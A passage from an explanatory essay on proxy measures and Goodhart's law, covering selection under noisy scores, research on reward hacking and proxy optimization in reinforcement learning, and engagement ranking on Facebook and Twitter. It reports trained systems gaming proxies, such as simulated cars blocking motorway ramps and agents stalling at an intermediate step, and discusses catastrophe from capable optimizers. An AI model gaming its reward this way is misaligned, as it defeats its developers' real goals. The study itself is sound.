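That 91 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93 percent of the people in the data were white. After calibration, a score with no information would give everyone a 93 percent chance of being white. Its error for a white applicant, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, would be only 0.07. Guessing whether someone's grades will be above the median gives an error of 0.69. A useless score would therefore also seem to predict race far better than it predicts grades. Coston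 calibrates to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from affecting the result, but calibration does not remove that effect.

A second model, trained to hide race, supports this reading. Its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with any acceptable outcome (0.14 to 0.21), but it also failed. Better evidence against the original model comes from an accuracy measure that doesn't depend on how common an outcome is and on which guessing scores 0.5. The original model scored 0.89 for race, 0.76 for the bar exam and only 0.63 for the first-year grades it was trained to predict.

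A model can also pass while predicting a bad proxy. Coston gives the example of scores meant to predict whether defendants will commit new crimes. Researchers have to check these scores against new arrests, which also depend on where police patrol, so a score could predict arrests better than race does and still predict crime poorly.

If race had been the forbidden outcome, the hospital score would probably have passed a version of the test that corrected for how common each outcome is. Black and white patients had nearly the same average score, so the score contained little information about race. A better test would have made cost the forbidden outcome and illness the acceptable one, then compared how well the score identified the costliest 3 percent of patients and the sickest 3 percent. Because these groups are the same size, the test would also have avoided the problem in the law school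 example. But a designer would have thought to forbid cost only after suspecting that it was the wrong target.

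## Why a measure that predicts well can fail as a training objective

The hospital score ranked existing patients, and scoring them did not change how ill they were. But developers often train a system to act in ways that raise its score. The system may then behave in ways that were rare or absent in the data the developers used to check the score, so a measure that ranked the old cases well may rank the new ones poorly.

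### Picking the best of 1,000

Even simple selection can go wrong. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate versions of a system and picks the one with the highest proxy score M. As in the model of El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, the proxy is the true value G plus an error:

M = G + error

Let G and the error be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between M and G is then 0.71, so R-squared is 0.5, about what the poverty formulas achieved in nine African countries.

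If G and the error are both normally distributed, M has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6 on the proxy. Half of the variance in M comes from G, so the winner's G is on average half its score, or about 2.3. Choosing with a perfect measure would give an average G of 3.2. The proxy score therefore overstates the winner's value, but choosing by it still achieves about 70 percent of the possible gain.

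Suppose instead that 99 percent of the versions have no error, and the other 1 percent have errors with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the error is still 1 and the correlation is still 0.71. But one of the roughly ten versions with large errors nearly always gets the highest proxy score. That score is about 15, while the version's true value is only about 0.2. A developer who knew only the correlation could not tell these two situations apart.

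A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The mixture above is not heavy-tailed, but with 1,000 options it behaves much like a distribution that is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error is independent of the goal and its tail is light enough, harder selection raises the goal without limit. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the gain eventually disappears, because an enormous score is then more likely to come from an extreme error than from real quality.

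El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of this failure, where optimizing the proxy further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal. They suggest that when the proxy's errors are thick-tailed and its correlation with the goal is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive, and that safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is much too strict for normally distributed errors, because the expected true value of the top-scoring version keeps rising as the number of versions grows.

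If the error is independent of the goal, selection can't do worse on average than picking at random, because a version with a given error is more likely to be selected if its true value is higher. Heavy tails in the error can therefore make selection ineffective, but selection can leave people worse off than before only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which harder selection drives the goal down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives another in which the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

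Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score a chat assistant's replies. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both are now known as Goodhart's law.

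*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that are grouped together under Goodhart's law. Each roughly corresponds to one of the cases discussed so far.

| Mechanism | How the link breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors | African families chosen for aid because the formula happened to underestimate their consumption |
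| Extremal | Selection reaches extreme values, where the usual relationship no longer holds | Traits get no worse than an earth floor and no schooling, while consumption can keep falling |
| Causal | Someone acts on the proxy and the goal does not follow | Owning a phone raises a Kenyan family's predicted income, but giving it a phone would not make it that much richer |
| Adversarial | People with other aims respond to the measure | Colombian officials changed answers to bring families under the cutoff |

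The Kenyan example is hypothetical, since nobody handed out phones to raise predicted incomes. But it shows why increasing a trait can be useless even when the trait is good enough for identifying poor people.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the regressional effect is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. It is also the mildest effect, as the example with normal distributions suggests. A training algorithm can cause extremal and causal failures by trying many actions and keeping those that score well, even if no official is dishonest.

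However, some proxies are flawed before anyone optimizes for them, so their failures are not examples of Goodhart's law. Medical cost, for example, understated Black patients' needs before anyone used it to choose patients.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that is incomplete rather than noisy. In their model, a person values several attributes and always prefers more of each, but a robot's proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

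Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. One possible path follows.

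| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further optimization | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide for most of the process, rising with the true value through the first three stages.

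Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If diversity were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise revenue and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Their main theorem is that, for any level of true value, however low, optimizing the proxy to the end will push the true value below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

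The theorem assumes that resources are limited, because otherwise revenue could grow without any loss of diversity. It also assumes that the robot keeps the same proxy and optimizes it all the way, since stopping at the third stage would have been ideal. An omitted attribute must also have a low minimum, because the minimum limits the damage, as zero does here.

The last assumption, called compactness, is that for any level of true value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every incomplete proxy is guaranteed to cause this kind of harm exactly when this condition holds.

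The paper proposes two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the attributes the proxy omits unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The other is to let a person update the proxy at regular intervals to list the attributes where an extra unit of resources would add the most value. In the example, these are revenue and quality at first, because they are scarce. After the third stage they are diversity and well-being, so the person should change the proxy or switch the robot off.

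Updating works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, for instance by greatly reducing diversity for almost no extra revenue. If the robot might do this, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model, provided the person lists both the most and the least valuable attributes at each step and the robot holds the rest fixed.

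### A philosopher's objections

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that proxies often fail but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation, partly because it is too weak. Under the theorem, optimization would do harm if the minimum were low enough, but the minimum may not be that low. If all four attributes in the example start at 3, the true value starts at 12. Maximizing the proxy then leaves no diversity or well-being but still raises the true value to 14.1.

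In another way, compactness is too strong. It never holds if there is a limit to how bad things can get, but optimizing a proxy can still do harm in a world with such a limit.

Neth proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, every truly best state has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Fully optimizing the proxy then can't reach a best state, because it drives all the omitted attributes to their minimums. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Full optimization must then end in a worse state than it started in.

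These conditions are easier to interpret than compactness and don't require unlimited harm. But Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. In the table, a state with no diversity, or one with no well-being, could still be worth 17.3 if the other three attributes were equal, which is better than the starting value of 16. Actual Balance therefore fails, even though optimizing the proxy still lowers the value to 14.1. It would be enough for the current state to be better than every state in which *all* the omitted attributes are at their minimums. Even that comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the main difficulty is deciding whether it is true of a particular system.

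Neth also calculates how much better measurement would be worth in the example. Optimizing the proxy instead of the true value loses 20 − 14.1 = 5.9, so it would be worth giving up as much as 5.9 in value to measure and optimize the true value.

The objection to updating the proxy is harder to answer. Updating requires knowing how much each attribute matters at every step, but people use proxies because they can't measure such things. A more modest plan is to stop optimizing when things get worse. Neth finds this plausible but points out that harm may appear late or have other causes. All these results concern the long run, and none of them shows how quickly a proxy will fail.

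### Why the goal rises before it falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why optimizing a proxy can first improve and then worsen performance on the true goal. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Its policy, or way of choosing actions, can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. If these frequencies are used as coordinates, the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. Each reward function is a direction in that space, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's measures how much they disagree.

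Take a simplified case with two coordinates, x and y, where x runs from 0 to 3 and y from 0 to 1. The proxy and the goal both favour y but disagree about x:

Proxy = 2y + x

Goal = 2y − x

The directions that raise the proxy and the goal fastest are 53 degrees apart. Starting from zero, the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add two units of y for each unit of x. This also raises the goal until y reaches its limit of 1, when x is 0.5, the proxy is 2.5 and the goal is 1.5. After that, only increasing x raises the proxy, and this lowers the goal. Training ends with the proxy at 5 and the goal at −1.

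The limit on y plays the same role as scarce resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Until the system reaches that limit, some changes still improve both the proxy and the goal. After that, all the remaining ways to raise the proxy may harm the goal.

This account suggests when to stop. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most θ. Training should stop when

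gain in proxy / change in frequencies < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

In the example, the size of the proxy reward is √5, or 2.24, and sin θ is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch but only 1 along the boundary, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the boundary, where the goal is highest. More generally, slow gains indicate that training is moving at a wide angle to the proxy, in a direction that could lower the goal.

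Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. As they optimized the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That rate doesn't transfer to real systems, whose designers choose proxies on purpose and train in much larger environments.

The stopping rule prevented the fall every time. But because it protects against the worst goal within the angle, it often stops training too soon, and on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. It also fails if the developer underestimates the angle. Estimating the angle requires some more expensive judgement of the goal, just as a poverty formula requires a consumption survey.

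### Staying near familiar behaviour

Another approach is to limit how far training may move a system from behaviour on which the proxy is known to work. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. They count a reward as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under that policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

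In one example, a few self-driving cars influence traffic in a simulator. The goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars stuck behind them never got onto it.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward. If each reward is measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

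gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the old policy's. To calculate it, we divide each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, average these ratios over the actions the new policy takes, and subtract 1.

The proxy equals r times the goal plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the goal under the reference policy. This remainder has variance 1 − r². A change in behaviour of size χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most the square root in the formula, so any further rise in the proxy must come from the goal.

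In the normal example, the bound is very conservative. With a correlation of 0.71, it guarantees that picking the best of four versions gains at least 0.32 standard deviations in the goal. With more than 12 versions, it guarantees no gain, although picking the best of 1,000 would gain 2.3 standard deviations. The bound is this conservative because it has to hold whether or not the errors are independent of the goal.

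The bound leads to a training objective that subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward:

Proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty.

Developers of chat assistants usually penalize another measure of change, called KL divergence, which gives less weight to very unusual outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail badly when errors are heavy-tailed. A model that behaves normally almost all the time, but very rarely produces an output with an enormous error, can get a huge proxy reward with almost no penalty.

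Laidlaw and colleagues tested the chi-squared penalty in five environments. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, for the best version of the penalty. The units differ by row.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
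| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did much worse than the reference policy in every environment, while those trained on the penalized proxy did better than the reference policy. Training with the penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement available from training on the goal itself in the traffic and insulin environments, but only 16 percent in the pandemic environment, perhaps because good policies there look very different from the reference policy.

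It also matters what the penalty measures. Giving a simulated diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but the reductions add up and lead to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in the patient's condition, not just the doses, prevented this.

These results are somewhat better than a developer should expect in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a real developer often can't observe. The chat assistant's "true" reward was also just the score from a larger reward model. A more basic limit is that the correlation describes only behaviour that the reference policy already produces, so a developer has to check the proxy again on the system's new behaviour to find out whether it still works halfway through training.

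### Is failure unavoidable?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI should expect proxies to fail. Nobody can write down everything people want, so the training objective is always somewhat wrong. Training adds more errors, because data are finite, models can't represent every function, and algorithms stop short of the best solution. Enough optimization may turn these errors into serious harm, and nobody can know in advance when that will happen. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

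Any training objective is almost certainly somewhat wrong, and even a small error can keep a system from reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching a goal earns a large reward, M, followed by a long stretch with almost none. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a reward of M/20 for each moment spent at a useful step on the way. The system then maximizes the proxy by staying at that step forever and never reaching the goal.

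But this doesn't mean that optimizing a proxy usually does harm. The true reward did not fall in four in five of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, and all five penalized proxies in the table beat the reference policy. The goal can keep improving when the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent. Maier and colleagues argue that such favourable conditions are unlikely when human preferences are complex and a proxy leaves so much out. That is plausible, but they support it with general reasoning and scattered examples, not with measurements of how often proxies fail.

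Developers want a model to be accurate on new data, but they train it to reduce its errors on the data they have. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data, as an example of Goodhart's law. Yet they also report that modern neural networks usually perform best when they are very large and fit their training data perfectly. This complicates their example, because reducing training error about as far as possible usually improves accuracy on new data.

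The argument for a limit is more persuasive for very capable systems that can act freely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system will cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. A random or very simple system is harmless under the same conditions, because causing great damage takes competence. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. Their model assumes that the system finds the best possible policy for its proxy. Real systems don't, so the result is better evidence of the danger from extremely capable systems than of how dangerous today's systems are.

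Finding the right limit is much easier when someone can readily check whether the goal is being met. A developer worried about overfitting can set aside some data, test the model on it throughout training, and stop when accuracy falls. A company that trains a system to hold people's attention has no similarly easy way to test whether those people are better off.

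## Social media feeds: engagement in place of value to the user

Social media companies can't directly observe whether people benefit from what they see, but they can record clicks, replies and viewing time, which the industry calls engagement. Most large platforms rank posts by the engagement they expect each to produce.

In April 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, predicted ten kinds of engagement for every tweet, including whether the user would reply, or linger for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Systems of this kind typically multiply each predicted probability by a weight and add up the results. With three kinds of engagement,

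Score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(long view)

Suppose the system has to rank two posts, and it gives a click a weight of 1 and a long view a weight of 2.

| | Recipe | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 6% |
| Chance of a long view | 10% | 5% |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Score if a reply has a weight of 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

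The recipe comes first if the weight on replies is below 4, and the insult comes first if it is above 4. The predictions are the same in both cases. Even if they are perfectly accurate, the order depends on how much the company values a reply relative to a click, which data about clicks and replies cannot determine.

Real weights differ just as widely. According to a Business Insider reporter's reading of X's source code, described in Social Media Today, copying a post's link is worth about 20 points, 40 times as much as a like, and a reply is worth about 5 points, ten times as much as a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that the 2023 formula also gave a high weight to a negative signal, the chance that a user would mark a tweet as uninteresting.

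### Facebook's new weights

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour interaction with friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research showed that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected people to spend less time on the site after the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

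Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions". A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. But the points did not depend on whether a comment was kind, so an argument with ten significant comments could earn a post as many points as 300 likes.

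Zuckerberg got some of what he wanted. Time on the site fell, the decline in comments slowed, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. Internal researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new system rewarded heavily.

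Publishers and politicians also adapted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 percent. Unlike the Colombian officials who falsified answers to get families under a cutoff, the party did not need to falsify anything. The angry comments were real, so checking the data would have found nothing wrong.

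These accounts don't show how much of the anger Facebook caused. Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own insults, and BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic when its chief executive complained that the system rewarded divisive posts. About 14 months after the change, data from the tracking company NewsWhip showed divisive topics and "angry" reactions doing well, but Nieman Lab acknowledged that such content might have risen anyway. Facebook's own tests are stronger evidence. When its data scientists reduced the boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares, less false content about civic and health topics spread.

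Facebook made that change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the new target). Facebook was now judging fixes to the proxy by their effect on the proxy itself, so a fix that worked by discouraging angry comments would look like a loss.

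Company spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is true, but the internal researchers had made the narrower claim that the change was making the platform angrier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. In 2021 the company expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

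### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outside researchers rarely see internal tests, so Milli, Carroll and their co-authors designed an audit that did not need Twitter's cooperation. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who took part a total of 1,730 times. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

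The table compares the algorithm's choices with the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference under the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see more such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
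| Wish to see more such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

An earlier version of *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that 62 percent of the political tweets the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the latest political tweets, and that 46 percent contained hostility to the other side, compared with 38 percent. The algorithm raised the share of political tweets from the other side from 11 to 16 percent, and the share from the reader's own side only from 48 to 50 percent, so it did not limit readers to their own side.

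Twitter's experiments showed that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users barely preferred its choices to the latest tweets overall, and for politics they preferred the latest tweets. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable proxy for what people want to see in general, but a bad one for politics, where people often reply because they are annoyed.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences (what people say they want) rather than revealed preferences (what a platform infers from their behaviour). For each person, they scored roughly twenty tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's and made readers happier.

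But most of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side. People also saw less hostility towards their own side, while hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for can therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. The researchers found a partial remedy. A three-point scale produces many ties, and when they broke these in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side, without lowering the feed's stated-preference score.

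The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so few civil posts from opponents may have been available. It also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them. The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and it measured only immediate reactions. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on polarization, although they could not capture a feed's influence on what people choose to post.

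Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later compared posts with the personal values of 715 X users, instead of with users' answers about each post. Their study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a standard list of 19 values, including humility and hedonism. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that fitted them, and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with.

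### Chips, salad and two selves

Companies may build such feeds because they put advertising revenue before their users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could misjudge what they want. A party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may be hoping the host won't refill it, but a kind host who judges only by what the guest ate will refill it anyway. Refilling the bowl would probably be right if it had held salad.

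Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. While that interest lasts, each post is worth v, and the user gives up W by not doing something else. But each post also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, which moves on to the next post whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Those extra posts are worth nothing and still cost W each. On average,

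Posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away altogether. The table shows some results when v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds reflective interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat compulsive | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
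| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| Most compulsive the user will accept | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| More compulsive still | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

If users go from viewing five posts per visit to ten, the platform can't tell from this whether it has doubled the value of a visit or destroyed it. If it keeps making the feed more compulsive, engagement rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. Because a gripping post can also be a good one, changes that raise engagement often make the feed both more valuable and more compulsive. In that case, the value to the user rises at first and falls later.

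Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest several ways to tell which kind of feed a platform has. The platform can ask people how long they meant to stay, since the extra time they spend, p/(1 − p) in the model, reveals how compulsive the feed is. It can look for longer visits from fewer people. Or it can insert a break, because someone who leaves at the first interruption was probably no longer enjoying the feed. They also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly as good as maximizing value when no content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable.

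The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people's reflective preferences are always right. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches football may like football and want to look serious, in which case the viewing record is the better guide. Reflective preferences are also not necessarily less biased toward one's own group. Milli, Carroll and their co-authors cite research on Facebook in which ranking by stated preference showed people fewer posts from their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did, but their own audit found that bias toward one's own political group remained when people were asked what they wanted.

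The model may also understate the harm. Users in the model correctly foresee how a visit will affect them, so none of them keeps using a platform that makes them worse off on average. But Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which some people became happier when researchers induced them to give up social media. A feed that is good for each user can also harm other people, and neither of a user's two selves in the model considers that harm.

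### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Platforms have far more behavioural data than survey answers, so it would be useful to know how much each behaviour reveals about value. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a latent variable, V, which is real but unrecorded and influences many recorded behaviours. For each item, V is 1 if the user values it and 0 if not. The goal is then to maximize the probability that V is 1, given everything the user did.

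To connect V with the data, the method needs an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning the designer is willing to assume. On Twitter the anchor was the "See less often" button, and the assumption was that nobody presses it on something they value. In the simplest version,

P(not valued | behaviour) = P(button | behaviour) / P(button | not valued)

Suppose people press the button on 2 percent of the items they don't value, but on only 0.2 percent of the items they reply to. Then 10 percent of the items they reply to are ones they don't value, and they value the other 90 percent.

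The simple version gives the wrong answer if a behaviour makes people more likely to press the button for a reason other than not wanting the item. If people press it on 1.6 percent of the items they click, the formula implies that 80 percent of clicked items are unwanted. But people often have to click on an item to find out that they don't want it, so they may be more likely to press the button on unwanted items they have clicked. If they press it on 4 percent of those items, the correct figure is 1.6/4, or 40 percent.

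Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem when they applied the method to three days of Twitter notifications to millions of users. They described the links between behaviours with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. The table shows the estimated probability that a user values a notification given each behaviour, with and without links from clicking or opening a notification to pressing the button. The model's starting probability, before any behaviour is observed, is 0.50.

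| Behaviour | Without the links | With the links |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Lingering for more than 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Both columns used the same data and anchor, but lingering over a tweet counted as strong evidence against it without the links and as strong evidence in its favour with them.

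The anchor serves as the reference measure in this method, as the consumption survey does in a proxy means test, but it is a much weaker one. The survey records consumption for every household in it, whereas Twitter gets data from the button only when a user presses it, and a user who doesn't press it may be satisfied or indifferent. The designers also assumed what the button meant without measuring it. A user might press it because an account they like sends too many notifications.

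Milli, Belli and Hardt needed a further assumption to estimate how often people open things they don't value. They assumed that all the notifications Twitter had sent at random were worthless to the people who received them, although a few must have been welcome. They call this step a heuristic that gives a rough estimate.

They tested the result by checking whether the inferences looked sensible, for example whether a reply counted for more than a click. This is weak support because they had added the missing links after seeing that the earlier inferences looked wrong. They recommend stronger checks, such as interviewing users about why they press a button and comparing the inferred value with survey answers, much as the hospital study compared predicted cost with other measures of health. A platform that trained its feed to raise the inferred value would need to repeat these checks, because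 people may reply or linger for different reasons once the feed encourages those actions.

### Surveys and published weights

Meta, which owns Facebook, now uses something closer to a consumption survey. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (Meta, 2026) describes a model for short videos that uses survey answers as well as likes and watch time. The survey asks randomly chosen viewers to rate on a five-point scale how closely a video fits their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta reports that the model increased satisfaction, engagement and the share of people who kept using the service.

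The survey measures interest better than watch time does. But a video can match someone's interests and still keep them up until two in the morning, so the survey would miss much of the harm that worries Kleinberg and colleagues. Asking people whether they were glad to have spent the time would come closer to measuring the latent goal.

X has instead made its ranking more open by releasing the code for its main feed, including the weights, in August 2026. Slashdot quotes an X executive as saying that outsiders could run parts of it. Researchers can now check how much a reply counts, but so can anyone who wants to provoke replies. Colombia faced the same trade-off with its poverty score.

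Users could also set the weights themselves. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested feeds that let people choose how much to favour different values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Epstein, quoted by Stanford HAI, warns that such feeds could merely echo personal tastes, a side effect that the Twitter audit found.

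A field experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network, suggests that a platform can reduce hostility without making its feed less enjoyable. Researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, and one that demoted toxic posts and people who post unusually often (Northwestern University, 2026). They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The engagement-based feed amplified toxic content and made people think politics was more polarized, while the third feed reduced divisive content and increased enjoyment, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*. Companies that depend on advertising would still want to know whether people spent as much time on the third feed.

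Changing the ranking may not undo its earlier effects. In a 2023 experiment, researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching back to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. This may be because people follow accounts the algorithm has shown them and still see those accounts in the chronological feed.

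## Chat assistants: approval in place of helpfulness

The developer of a chat assistant can ask people directly what they value, by showing them two answers to the same question and recording which one they prefer, while a social media company has to guess from clicks and replies. The recorded preference seems a better proxy than engagement, since the person has at least read and judged both answers. But it doesn't show whether they preferred an answer because it was helpful or because it told them they were right, and either may be the reason.

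### From comparisons to a reward

Training from human preferences usually has four steps.

1. Developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good replies. The result is the starting model.
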